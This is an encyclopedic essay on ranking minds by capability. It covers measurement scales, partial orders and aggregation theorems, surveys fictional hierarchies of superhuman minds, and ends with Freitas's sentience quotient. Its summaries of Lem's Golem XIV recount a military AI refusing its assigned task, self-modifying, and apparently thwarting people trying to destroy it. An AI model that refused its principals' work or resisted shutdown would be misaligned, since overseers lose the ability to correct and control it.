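# Scales of intelligence and whether minds can be ranked by capability

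## What it means to rank minds

People say that one colleague is smarter than another, that dogs are smarter than hamsters, and that a machine may one day be smarter than anyone. A scale of intelligence extends this comparison to all actual and possible minds, ranking animals, humans, machines and imagined beings from least to most capable. Novelists and futurists create such scales to picture minds far greater than the human one. Animal behaviour researchers want them for comparing species, and forecasters want them for judging how much machines have advanced and how much more they might.

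People who place minds on a ladder usually combine three claims. The first is that minds have an order, so that of any two, either one is more capable or they tie. The second is that a number can express this order, as a thermometer reading expresses the warmth of a room. The third is that minds fall into levels, with more than a small difference between one level and the next. Some of these claims can be true without the others. Army ranks, for example, have an order and levels but no meaningful number, since nobody asks how many times a captain exceeds a sergeant. Height has an order and a number but no levels.

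### Smarter in what respect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes comparison as a three-place relation between two things and the respect in which they are compared. Some philosophers hold that a comparison makes no sense until that respect is clear. For scales of intelligence, the respect is capability, meaning what a mind can work out, learn, plan or understand.

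Capability differs from knowledge. A physics student today knows more about gravity than Isaac Newton did, but is very unlikely to be the more capable physicist. Capability also differs from speed. A mind that takes the same steps ten times as fast reaches the same answers sooner, which makes it more capable only when there is a deadline or when the slower mind would never finish. Capability is also separate from consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person and presumably feels nothing.

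Readers most easily confuse capability with moral worth, or how much a being's interests count, perhaps because "higher" and "lower" suggest both. An infant can do far less than an adult, but hardly anyone concludes that its pain matters less. A ranking by capability implies nothing about worth without a further moral premise, such as that the interests of more capable beings count more, and that premise needs its own argument.

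### Total and partial orders

Suppose three minds take tests of memory and reasoning, where higher scores are better. Mind A scores 9 for memory and 4 for reasoning, or (9, 4). Mind B scores (5, 7) and mind C scores (4, 3).

Suppose three minds, A, B and C, are compared on memory and reasoning. One mind *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every ability considered and better at one or more. A dominates C because it is better at both, and B also dominates C. A has a better memory than B, but B reasons better, so neither dominates the other. Two such minds are *incomparable*.

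Mathematicians call a ranking a *total order* if it can compare any two things, as alphabetical order does for words in a dictionary. A *partial order* can leave some pairs unranked. In a family ordered by descent, for example, a grandmother comes before her grandson, but neither of two cousins comes before the other. Both kinds of order are transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Dominance always yields a partial order, but the order is not total if any two minds are each better than the other at something.

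Dominance is hard to achieve because it fails if the generally weaker mind does better at even one ability. Each ability added to the list is another chance for that to happen, which is why the technology writer Kevin Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions threatens the idea of a ladder of minds. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which makes dominance more likely. Psychologists summarize this tendency as the general factor.

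Incomparable minds are not equals, as a small change to the example shows. If A's reasoning rises from 4 to 5, the resulting mind, (9, 5), dominates A. If A and B were tied, this improved mind would have to rank above B. But it still reasons less well than B, so dominance ranks neither above the other. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls the general form of this reasoning the Small Improvement Argument, and philosophers use it to argue that two things may not be equally good even when neither is better.

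Philosophers disagree about whether A and B also lack an order *overall*, once both abilities are taken into account. Chang holds that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that their fields were too different for them to be equally creative. She thinks they are still comparable, through a fourth relation she calls being "on a par". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the view, defended chiefly by John Broome, that such cases are only vague. "Smarter" would then resemble "bald", in that A would be smarter than B, less smart or equally smart, but it would be indeterminate which. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defend a principle that fits this view. They argue that for every comparative expression in natural language, including "smarter than", one of the two things compared is at least as much so as the other. On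 their account, A and B have an order whether or not anyone can find it.

The dispute matters less for ranking minds than it seems to. Even if the order of A and B is indeterminate, there are still no grounds for ranking either one higher. All sides agree that C ranks below both.

### What a number adds

Giving each mind a single score assumes that any two minds can be ranked as higher, lower or equal, because any two numbers can be. How much information the scores give beyond this order depends on the kind of scale.

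The standard classification comes from Stevens (1946). *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* sorts scales into four types by which changes to the numbers preserve all their information. The lowest type is the nominal scale, whose numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. The numbers in the other three types also indicate order.

An *ordinal scale* gives the order of things but not the size of the gaps between them. The usual example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest) by which ones scratch which. The difference in hardness between 3 and 4 need not equal the difference between 4 and 5. Any other numbers that kept the minerals in the same order would work equally well.

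On an *interval scale*, such as Celsius temperature, equal gaps in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. The Celsius zero is a convention, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out. A *ratio scale*, such as mass in kilograms, has a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful.

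Different claims about minds require different kinds of scale. The claim that a machine is more capable than any human requires only an ordinal scale. The claim that it is as far above humans as humans are above mice compares two gaps, so it requires an interval scale. The claim that one mind is twice as intelligent as another requires a ratio scale, which needs an account of what zero intelligence would be.

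Stevens listed scales of intelligence among his examples of ordinal scales, alongside those for mineral hardness and leather quality. Further on, he described intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones, and he saw no need to define a zero for them. Strictly speaking, researchers shouldn't average ordinal scores, because averaging requires equal gaps between points on the scale, but he granted that doing so often gives fruitful results.

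An attribute first measured on one type of scale may later be measured on another. Hardness is ordinal when tested by scratching, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention other methods, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, that allow a ratio scale. Someone might do the same for intelligence, though theorists of measurement have long disagreed about whether this is possible for psychological attributes. The physicist Norman Campbell, an opponent of Stevens, argued that putting sensations in a consistent order does not yet justify describing them with sums and ratios. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use Stevens's classification to design statistical software overlook old criticisms of it and decades of newer methods of data analysis. Even if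 they are right, a ranking is doubtful if it changes when someone renumbers a test's results without changing their order.

### Making one score out of several

Most proposals for a single score combine several abilities, so the order of A and B depends on how those abilities are weighted. The obvious method is to average them with equal weights, which puts A first, at 6.5 to B's 6. Someone who thinks reasoning matters more might give it three quarters of the weight and memory one quarter, which puts B first, at 6.5 to 5.25. The two tie when memory carries three sevenths of the weight, and A leads when it carries more.

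Renumbering the scores can have the same effect. If the reasoning test is ordinal, its scores can be squared, because 49, 16 and 9 are in the same order as 7, 4 and 3. With equal weights, the squared scores put B far ahead.

| Mind | Memory | Reasoning | Average, equal weights | Average, weights ¼ and ¾ | Average, equal weights, reasoning squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.25 | 12.5 |
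| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 27 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 6.5 |

C is last in every column, and no choice of positive weights or order-preserving renumbering could lift it above A or B.

Better scales would help only in part. If both tests had ratio scales, one could multiply the scores instead of averaging them. A would then win by 36 to 35, and no change of units could reverse that result. But multiplying is also a choice, and counting the reasoning score twice would put B ahead by 245 to 144.

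The tests may not even share a type of scale. The number of digits a mind can repeat back is a count with a true zero, while a mark on a reasoning test may be only ordinal. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, examine this problem for concepts in general, including democracy and biodiversity. One could discard information from the richer scale, or enrich the poorer one by replacing each score with the number of rivals it beats. Suppose we apply the second remedy to both tests. A beats two minds at memory and one at reasoning, B beats one and two, and they tie at 3. If we then add a fourth mind, D, with (3, 5), it beats A at reasoning and loses to B on both tests, so the totals become 4 for A and 5 for B. Adding D has put B above A although neither has changed, and a scale meant to cover every possible mind would always have another mind to add.

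Kenneth Arrow, the economist, proved in 1951 that trouble of this sort is general. His subject was how to combine the preferences of many people into one social ranking, but D’Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, carry the result over to words like "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent" by letting each underlying ability play the part of a voter. Suppose that the abilities have only ordinal scales, with no common unit between them, and that there are at least three things to rank. One might ask the following of a rule for ranking them overall:

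- It gives a transitive ranking, with no pair left out, for every possible set of scores.
- If one mind is better than another at every ability, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two minds depends on their own scores and on nobody else's. (Counting beaten rivals fails here, as D showed.)
- No single ability decides every comparison in which two minds differ at it.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule can meet all of these demands together.

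At least one of the theorem's conditions has to be given up, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider several candidates. One is the requirement that the rule handle every possible set of scores. They observe that a person with extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning would be unusual, so a rule for "intelligent" might not need to handle such people. They do not think this helps much, because versions of the theorem hold even for a narrower range of cases. The argument also seems suited to humans in particular, since a scale that covers bats, octopuses and computer programs as well as people can hardly dismiss minds with very uneven abilities as unrealistic.

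D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer to give up either the assumption that the scales are merely ordinal and share no unit, or the demand for a complete and transitive ranking. Without transitivity, a ranking can run in a circle. Suppose the mind that wins on more abilities ranks higher, and three minds score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three abilities. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each on two abilities out of three. Giving up completeness leads back to a partial order, in which some minds can't be ranked against each other. If the scales carry more than ordinal information, many rules for combining them become possible, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden tentatively conclude that for most words like "smart", several rules are acceptable at once. On that account, "A is smarter than B" can be true under some acceptable rules and false under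 others, while "A is smarter than C" is true under all of them.

Hedden and Nebel discuss a later theorem, by Anna Khmelnitskaya, that gives a similarly negative result for abilities measured on different types of scale. They argue that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of measurement and that overall comparisons are still possible, but they leave open how to make them.

### Levels

The simplest way to get levels is to choose a cut-off. D'Ambrosio and Hedden treat "athletic" this way, with the context supplying a standard and anyone who ranks at least that high counting as athletic. If the standard for "highly capable" is an average of 6, A and B both qualify under equal weights, but under the weights that favour reasoning, A drops to 5.25 and no longer qualifies. A level set by a cut-off is therefore subject to every uncertainty in the underlying score, and the choice of 6 rather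 than 5 also needs a justification.

Levels can also exist without any score. A and B both dominate C, so one could put A and B on an upper level, unranked against each other, and C on a lower one. These levels are coherent without a total order, but adding another mind can break them. D, with (3, 5), ranks below B, but is incomparable with A because it reasons better, and incomparable with C because it remembers less. D cannot join the upper level because B dominates it. It cannot join the lower level either, because everyone above must dominate everyone below, and A does not dominate D.

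People who speak of levels of mind often mean something stronger than either arrangement. Temperature rises smoothly, but water at sea level boils at 100 °C, and that point would matter even if nobody had numbered it. Similarly, a level of mind in this sense would begin where a change in what a mind can do makes much else possible, as learning to read gives a person access to whatever other people have written down.

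## Levels of mind in fiction

Novelists who write about minds greater than human ones usually give them levels of this strong kind. Stanisław Lem, Vernor Vinge and the contributors to the shared online setting Orion's Arm each built a hierarchy that rises far above humanity. Ted Chiang wrote a story from the point of view of a mind as it outgrows the human one. Greg Egan, however, wrote a novel in which fairly ordinary minds achieve a great deal without rising to a higher level.

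Fictional hierarchies are not evidence about real minds, since an author can make any ranking true in a story. But an author who describes a hierarchy in detail has to answer questions that a mere mention of "higher minds" leaves open, such as what the barrier between two levels is, whether there is more than one way up, and who could tell a mind's level.

### Lem's zones of silence

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem published *Golem XIV* in 1981, and the English translation is in his book *Imaginary Magnitude*. Golem is a computer that the American military built to plan wars. It refused because it thought the strategy futile, and it now lectures to scholars at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its last lecture, "About Itself", introduces toposophy, roughly the study of the possible forms of intelligence and the routes between them.

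Golem asks its listeners to imagine a scale with the human brain at zero and animal brains below it, and then to imagine inflating the human brain like a balloon. The brain climbs steadily to an IQ of 200, then 300, then 400, until it enters a "zone of silence", as a balloon rises into a layer of cloud. If it comes out at the top, it is a very different sort of mind. There are more zones above this one, but Golem doesn't know how many.

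A brain that grows into a zone of silence loses its existing functions before it can work as a stronger one. Evolution can't take a species across the zone because animals in that condition don't survive, so something has to rebuild the brain from outside. Golem managed this by dividing itself in two so that one part could rebuild the other, and it kept a rescue routine to revive it if the attempt failed. It later realized that the routine couldn't have worked, because the changes were partly irreversible, and that it had been lucky.

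Golem compares the frontier between levels to the surface between a liquid and a gas, so crossing it is more like water boiling than like reaching a pass mark in an examination. Protein stopped the human brain by limiting how efficient networks of nerve cells can be. Later barriers have other causes, and Golem admits that it does not know why the obstacles cluster into layers. If they were spread evenly, intelligence would just get gradually harder to increase, and there would be no levels. Golem points out that matter also clusters into atoms and stars, but concedes that this does not explain the layers.

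The levels of mind Golem describes branch like a tree, although Golem calls them a ladder. Every zone has more than one way through. The first has two, and Golem took the shorter one by accident. An earlier machine, Golem XIII, went deep into the zone and at once rose higher than Golem did, but it got stuck there and disintegrated. The engineers didn't understand what was happening and diagnosed a "schizophrenic defect". Another machine, Honest Annie, has crossed one more zone than Golem, and her zone has at least three solutions. Some routes lead to further ascents and others don't, and no mind can tell in advance which kind it has taken. Golem compares this to the evolution of insects, whose external skeletons, it says, committed them to producing species after species without getting further. Somewhere above the twelfth zone, the tree divides again into minds concentrated in one place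 and minds so spread out that an astronomer might photograph one and mistake it for a nebula.

Counting the zones a mind has crossed would give it a number, but two minds that crossed the same zone by different routes would get the same score while differing in almost everything else. Golem XIII also raises the question of whether a mind that stands higher but can go no further outranks one that stands lower and can still rise, and counting zones can't settle it.

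Between levels, Golem claims something closer to dominance. A higher mind can contain a lower one's picture of the world, which is how Golem can talk to people at all. But it doesn't claim to share everything human. It has no love and doesn't want any, and it says that it could become a person only by degrading itself intellectually. According to the book's instructions for visitors, reproduced on Lem.pl, Golem may behave as if it had a character but has none in any sense that people would recognize. In remarks published in Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, Lem said that writing the lecture led him to conclude that a brain can be separated from a personality, but that he did not share Golem's view that human emotion is redundant. Someone who counts emotional understanding as an ability might therefore call Golem and a human incomparable. Golem would presumably reply that it understands love but chooses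 not to feel it.

According to Golem, a mind's place in this order is visible only from above. A traveller on a globe can go round forever without meeting an edge, and only an observer off the globe can see that the surface is finite. In the same way, a mind never notices the limits it thinks within, so it can't tell whether it has really got beyond them or only seems to have. The tasks that would measure its growth don't help either, because it can solve them only after it has grown.

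If this is right, it undermines much of what Golem says. Golem stands one zone above humanity, yet it tells its audience that a twelfth-zone brain would need an ocean to cool it and that one of the eighteenth zone would turn the continents to lava. It does call these ideas conjectural, and it bases its estimate of how many zones there are on fragmentary calculations. Its listeners are worse off, since they can't check even the claim that Golem stands above *them*. What they can check is physical. Honest Annie goes on working after somebody cuts off her electricity, and the engineers know this although they can't explain it. (Golem says that she releases nuclear energy by thinking.)

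Golem could have gone higher itself. It stopped one step beyond humanity, and it tells its listeners that "you understand me a little, because I pause on the road". It waits mainly because choosing one route upward would mean giving up all the others, which it says matters more to it than any duty to its audience. Even while it waits, Golem finds it hard to speak to humans. It compares this to giving birth to a leviathan through the eye of a needle, which is possible only if the leviathan is first shrunk to something like a flea. As the gap between two minds widens, the stronger can no longer tell the weaker anything important, and its awareness of how much it is leaving out inclines it to say nothing. The journal article *To Hear the Other* observes that the lecture halls gradually empty as Golem comes to realize that it cannot make inhuman words comprehensible.

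Then Golem does fall silent. In the afterword, an MIT researcher who worked with it recalls that at 2:10 one morning both machines began to draw more power than usual. Golem took 90 per cent of its permitted supply for nine minutes, and then consumption stopped completely. Investigators later found worn contacts and weak radioactivity. Most of them thought the machines had deliberately damaged themselves so that no one could revive them. The researcher doesn't know whether Golem ascended or died in the attempt, and Golem's own lecture implies that no human could tell.

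### Vinge's Powers

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, had trouble writing about minds more intelligent than humans at the start of his career. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer link has raised to roughly the human level. The obvious sequel would have raised a human's intelligence in the same way. In his introduction to a later reprint, Vinge recalls that he never wrote that sequel but once tried something similar, which John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, rejected. Campbell's letter began by telling Vinge that he couldn't write this story and that nobody else could either.

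In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that the difficulty had spread to the whole genre. He said that writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly were running into an opaque wall across the future. If machines soon overtake people, a story set a thousand years from now ought to be about the machines, and Campbell's objection applies to any such story.

Vernor Vinge's Zones of Thought novels, which began with *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), get around the wall by changing the laws of physics. His zones, which are unrelated to Lem's, are regions of space, and how well a mind or machine can work depends on its distance from the centre of the galaxy. In the Unthinking Depths, near the centre, even human intelligence fails. Earth lies further out, in the Slow Zone, where people can think but nothing can travel faster than light and nobody can build a machine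 that outthinks its makers. Next is the Beyond, which allows faster-than-light ships and smarter automation, and more of both towards its outer edge. The outermost zone is the Transcend, home of the Powers, which began as more ordinary civilizations or machines and became something like gods.

The arrangement lets a novelist give mortals adventures that matter in a galaxy that also contains gods. A Power can't come down and run the lives of people in the Slow Zone, because it would stop being a Power there. Powers deal with the Beyond at reduced strength or through agents, and most lose interest in mortals within a few years. Scholars in the Beyond who study Powers call their subject "applied theology".

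The zones in Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* are an odd hierarchy of minds because they rank places, ordered from the centre outwards by the greatest mind each can support. A brilliant person and a dull one can live side by side in the Slow Zone, and the order of the zones does not show how one Power compares with another.

Within a zone, Vinge's minds vary in ways that are hard to rank. The Tines of *A Fire Upon the Deep* are doglike animals that think in packs. A pack of four to eight makes one person, about as intelligent as a human, while a single member alone is hardly more than a beast. In *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), set entirely in the Slow Zone, a tyrannical society infects specialists with a virus that induces "Focus", an obsession with their work that makes them brilliant at it and helpless at most other things. A Focused translator translates better than before but is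 a much worse judge of anything else, so by the standard of dominance, the person before Focus and the person after it can't be ranked against each other.

Mortals in these books can rank Powers, up to a point, by watching what happens to them. *A Fire Upon the Deep* opens with humans reawakening an ancient and malevolent intelligence, the Blight, in an archive at the lower edge of the Transcend. A Power known as Old One takes an interest, and the Blight kills it. Everybody in the Beyond can see that the Blight won, though nobody there understands how. Before it dies, Old One puts fragments of its plans into the head of a human, Pham Nuwen, who carries them out without fully understanding them. An ancient device then extends the Slow Zone outwards over the Blight. The Blight dies because the Slow Zone can't support it, so no rival has to outthink it.

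### The six levels of Orion's Arm

Orion's Arm is a fictional encyclopedia from the distant future that volunteers have been writing since the early 2000s. They took the idea of successive "singularities" from Vinge and the word "toposophic" from Lem. A toposophic level is a grade of mind separated from the grade below by a barrier that the lower mind cannot reason its way across. Orion's Arm's *Singularity Levels* sets out the best-known version, which puts humans and other beings of roughly their ability at level zero, or S0. Six levels, S1 to S6, lie above that, and the encyclopedia mentions a seventh and more as hypothetical.

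In Orion's Arm, a mind needs new forms of thought as well as more hardware to cross a barrier. *Toposophic Mindmaps* includes a reconstruction of one being's ascent, in which its ability crashes just before the crossing and spikes erratically at the barrier, much as Lem's brains falter in a zone of silence.

*Toposophic Levels and Mental Abilities*, from Orion's Arm, gives the fullest account of how the levels differ. It compares minds by their awareness of their surroundings, powers of expression and internal structure.

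| Level | Awareness | Expression | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Relevant details only, with a lag of up to hundreds of milliseconds | Natural languages, which depend heavily on context | One conscious train of thought at a time |
| S1 | Minute detail, almost at once | Languages whose words can come in any order or all together | Many trains of thought in parallel, each open to inspection |
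| S2 | Everything relevant that its sensors can detect | Languages that can convey any experience of a lower mind | Layers of thought, with outer layers able to rewrite deeper ones |
| S3 | Hundreds of thousands of unrelated environments at once | Can place ideas directly in an S2 mind | Apparently a collective of many layered minds |

The entry for S1 is the most convincing, because its author could start from a human weakness and remove it. An S1 can follow its own reasoning while it is reasoning, which people can't do. People find it hard to describe a taste to someone who has never had it, but an S2 could convey the taste of apple pie to someone who had never seen an apple. The S3 entry is more tentative, with "apparently" in every other sentence. According to the S4 entry, specialists below that level can offer almost nothing except numbers. The S5 entry has nothing under its heading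 for expression, and the only claim in its section on internal structure is that thinking is thousands of trillions of times faster than a human's. An S6 is described as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ times as intelligent as an ordinary person.

Figures like these require a ratio scale, and the setting doesn't provide one. The article on mind maps gives equally exact figures, with the average S1 about 15,600 times as capable as an ordinary person and the average S2 about 5.1 billion times. It isn't clear what quantity is being compared. It may be the number of things a mind can do at once, since an S1 can run over 15,000 human-sized bodies and take in 75,000 streams of sensation simultaneously. But an office with 15,000 employees can also do many things at once, and the point of a toposophic barrier is that a crowd of lower minds doesn't add up to a higher one.

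*Singularity Levels* describes the S number as a measure of creative problem-solving and several other qualities, and allows fractions such as 1.1 and 1.2. Fractions suit a quantity that rises smoothly better than a series of leaps, unless a mind can improve a good deal within its level without coming to understand the next one. The contributors seem to have intended this kind of improvement, which resembles the rise of Lem's balloon between clouds.

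In everyday use, the S scale ranks minds along a single line, but several details of the setting don't fit that ranking. Some animals surpass S0 minds in limited areas, and a dog's mind map has a peak for smell, while a human's has peaks for symbols and self-awareness. No two S1s are alike, and some lack abilities that others have. One of the setting's diagrams shows the kinds of mind as overlapping regions, most of which include an area that no other kind shares. If the regions represent abilities, no level above the human one has all the abilities of the level below it.

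An S1 is fully aware of its own thinking, whereas an S2 never knows everything that is going on inside itself. The text says this might look like a step backwards but calls it a net improvement, because an S2 can inspect any one part of itself far more deeply. It also suggests that an S2 could know everything if it wished, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it never does. If an S1 does have an ability that an S2 lacks, then S2 doesn't dominate S1. Whether S2 is a net improvement then depends on how breadth of self-awareness is weighed against depth, and somebody who weighted the two differently could reverse the order.

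The setting's imaginary scholars also disagree. Orion's Arm's *Toposophic Scales* lists several systems and warns that a reader who moves from one database to another may find a completely different notation. One scale stops at six, another at eight and a third at ten. A scale designed for machines divides the levels near the human one more finely, but sometimes suits biological minds less well. A scale by the fictional scholar Anedra Forad groups S1 with S2, S3 with S4, and S5 with S6 in successive classes. The systems mostly agree on how minds rank but differ over where to draw the lines, as one would expect if the scholars were choosing cut-offs rather than discovering barriers.

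Forad's scale is the most carefully reasoned of them. According to Orion's Arm, Forad and colleagues went through thousands of hours of recordings and other studies to work out what made one being different from the rest. They sorted minds by the kinds of thought available to them. The lowest class has sensation, emotion and basic cognition. The next adds language, self-awareness, rationality and number, and the one above that adds powers with names such as "foresight" and "translogic". Each class keeps the abilities of the classes below it, so the order comes close to dominance. Forad then divided the classes into tiers and sub-tiers, each supposedly an order of magnitude finer, like the decimetres and centimetres on a ruler, but a list of new kinds of thought gives no basis for such measurements. Critics within the setting complain that the scale ignores how a mind is built. It couldn't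 place certain specialized machines, although they did much of civilization's work.

Orion's Arm is stricter than Lem about who can verify a rating. Nobody below a great mind's own level can know its exact rating, the great minds tend not to answer when asked, and a meaningful check may be impossible even for them. Ordinary beings take much of what they believe about the higher levels on faith from higher beings. Judging lesser beings is easy compared with judging equals. S1s test one another with a version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from conversation whether the other party is a thinking being, but they struggle to settle who qualifies. They also have a reliable test for whether a lesser being counts as S0, though nobody at S0 can follow their explanation of it. Ordinary scientists can still study a great mind's size, its gross physical features and some of its capabilities.

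Whether S6 is the highest level is also disputed, and *Maximum Toposophic Level* (Boese, 2011) collects the theories. Some scholars hold that greater intelligence is impossible, some that it is possible but inevitably insane, and some that the S6 minds have reached a dead end and others would have to ascend by a different route, as in Lem's tree. In 2024 another contributor added a more damaging suggestion, that the scale probably becomes inaccurate, arbitrary or meaningless beyond the sixth level. Two minds that each span millions of stars might differ too much to be usefully put in the same class. If differences in structure can make a common scale useless for minds that large, they might also do so at lower levels, and the setting already says that S2s are more diverse than S1s.

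### A greater mind from the inside

Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) is told from the viewpoint of the greater mind, whereas Lem, Vinge and the contributors to Orion's Arm mostly write from the viewpoint of lesser ones. Its narrator, Leon Greco, suffers brain damage after falling through ice, and doctors treat him with an experimental hormone that regrows nerve cells. The hormone also makes him more intelligent with each dose, and he is soon evading the Central Intelligence Agency and stealing more of the drug. In his notes to the collection *Stories of Your Life and Others* (2002), Chiang says he was thinking about the point at which quantitative improvements, such as a better memory, turn into a different way of thinking.

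The early stages are easy to follow because Chiang can show Greco reading faster, remembering more and seeing patterns sooner. Later Greco finds ordinary language inadequate for his thoughts and designs a new one. Readers learn what it is for but never see any of it, and they also have to take his word that he can now perceive the workings of his own mind. Although the story is in the first person throughout, Greco's mind at its height is about as closed to the reader as Golem's.

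At first, Chiang's enhanced minds can be ranked by the number of doses they have received. Then Greco discovers a second patient, Reynolds, who announces himself through a pattern in the stock market that no ordinary investor would notice. Only these two men can recognize each other's ability, and they want different things. Greco cares about understanding for its own sake, while Reynolds intends to save the world and has practised influencing other people. They fight, and Reynolds destroys Greco with a single spoken word, which triggers a self-destructive response when Greco works out what it means. The result shows that Reynolds was better at that kind of fight, but it doesn't obviously show that he was more intelligent.

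Greg Egan's *Incandescence* (2008) has no higher kinds of mind. One of its two stories follows small creatures who live inside a rock orbiting a collapsed star. They can't see the sky, and they have no tradition of physics. By measuring how weights behave in different parts of their home and arguing about the results, they arrive at something equivalent to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The brains they already have are enough, given patience, cooperation and the motive of saving their home from danger. The physicist David Deutsch defends a view of this kind, universality, which holds that any mind able to create explanations can in principle understand whatever can be understood.

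A novel can't establish that, and this one is open to an obvious objection. Egan could write out his creatures' reasoning because Einstein had already developed the theory. Any theory humans possess is within human reach, so a story about reaching one is no evidence about theories that might lie beyond that reach.

### What a writer cannot put on the page

Campbell's objection to Vinge was too sweeping, because much of what would make a character superhuman is easy to write. A novelist can spend a month on a remark that the character makes in a second. The novelist can also look up facts for a character with an encyclopedic memory, and copy a grandmaster's moves for one who plays chess better than the novelist does. Because the novelist decides how everything turns out, a plan no real person could rely on will work perfectly in the story. In his 1993 essay, Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity,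 which is a human mind running faster, from a strong kind that would be more than that, and a patient writer can portray the weak kind with little trouble.

Writers cannot have the thoughts of a mind greater than their own, so they show something else. They may show the results of those thoughts, as in the afterword to *Golem XIV*, where conspirators who want to blow up both machines suffer one accident after another. Their brakes jam, their radio transmitter fails, two of them fall ill with meningitis, and four die as they load the dynamite. The accidents happen further and further from the building, and one of the plotters concludes that something is reaching out to stop them. Writers may also show speed, as Orion's Arm does with its trillions, or silence, as Lem does when Golem stops talking. Or they may describe the witnesses. Lem's researcher compares losing Golem to the setting of a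 huge sun, and Vinge begins *A Fire Upon the Deep* by asking how to describe what is happening and admitting that even an omniscient narrator quails.

These devices would all read the same if there were no higher thought behind them. A run of accidents may only be bad luck, silence may mean that the machine has broken, and people have often been in awe of things that turned out to be ordinary. So when a story persuades readers that a character has a higher kind of mind, it does so with evidence that a merely fast or lucky mind could also produce.

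The author's problem is very weak evidence about whether such minds are possible. Writers can't write down thoughts they can't have, and this would be true even if humans were the cleverest beings possible. Nor does a writer's failure show that a thought is permanently out of human reach. A novelist in 1850 could have invented a heroine who discovers a new theory of gravity, and could have described her excitement and her colleagues' astonishment, but could not have written out general relativity, which students now learn at university. The novelist would have been just as unable to write down a thought that nobody had had yet as one that no human could ever have.

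The stories are also too pessimistic about whether lesser minds can judge greater ones. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone who could not quickly find the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633 can confirm in a minute that 89 and 97 do. Chess spectators who would lose to either of two grandmasters can still tell which is stronger by watching them play each other, much as Vinge's mortals learn which Power is stronger when the Blight kills Old One. But this kind of judging works only where there is a result to check or a contest to watch, and it ranks minds on one ability at a time. The spectators can't tell from the result how far apart the players are, or which of them is better at anything other than chess.

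## Ranking brains by processing rate and mass

If capability depended on a few physical properties of brains, people could rank minds far above their own, because they could measure those properties without understanding the minds' thoughts. The ranking would also use a quantity with units, which the figures in Orion's Arm lack. Robert Freitas (1984) proposed such a scale, the sentience quotient (SQ), in *Xenopsychology*, an article for *Analog* about how extraterrestrials might think. He meant it to apply to any intelligent being in the universe.

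### The sentience quotient

Freitas starts from the premise that every intelligent system uses some amount of matter to process information. In general, he argues, a brain can be more intelligent if it can process more information in less time. He also favours light brains, because signals take longer to cross a heavy one and it has more trouble getting rid of heat. He therefore divides a brain's processing rate *I*, in bits per second, by its mass *M*, in kilograms, and takes the base-10 logarithm:

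SQ = log₁₀(*I* / *M*)

A bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra point means ten times as many bits per second per kilogram.

To place humans on the scale, Freitas uses figures for one neuron, or nerve cell. He gives it a mass of about 10⁻¹⁰ kg and a rate of 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second. Dividing 1,000 by 10⁻¹⁰ gives 10¹³, whose logarithm is 13. The higher rate gives about 13.5, and Freitas settles on +13. The number of neurons in a brain doesn't affect the result, since doubling it doubles both the rate and the mass.

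| | Bits per second | Mass in kg | SQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst imaginable brain | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁵² | −70 |
| Most plants | not given | not given | about −2 |
| Venus flytrap | 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | about +1 |
| Apple II home computer | not given | not given | +5 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | not given | not given | about +9 |
| Human neuron | 1,000 to 3,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | +13 |
| Josephson junction gate (a superconducting switch) | 10¹¹ | 10⁻¹² | +23 |
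| Best possible brain, per kilogram | 10⁵⁰ | 1 | +50 |

The worst imaginable brain is a single neuron with the mass of the universe that takes the age of the universe to process one bit. This lower limit is more a convenient choice than a law of nature. A brain that processed nothing would have no SQ, because zero has no logarithm.

Freitas takes the upper limit from a quantum-mechanical argument by Hans Bremermann of the University of California at Berkeley. Each bit needs a physical carrier, and the most efficient one is an energy level. Levels must differ by at least *h*/*T* to be distinguishable within a time *T*, where *h* is Planck's constant. A brain with total energy *E* can therefore hold at most *E* ÷ (*h*/*T*) bits, and reading them takes a time *T*, so its rate can't exceed *E*/*h*. If all the brain's mass counts as energy, *E* is *mc*², and the limit is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second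 per kilogram.

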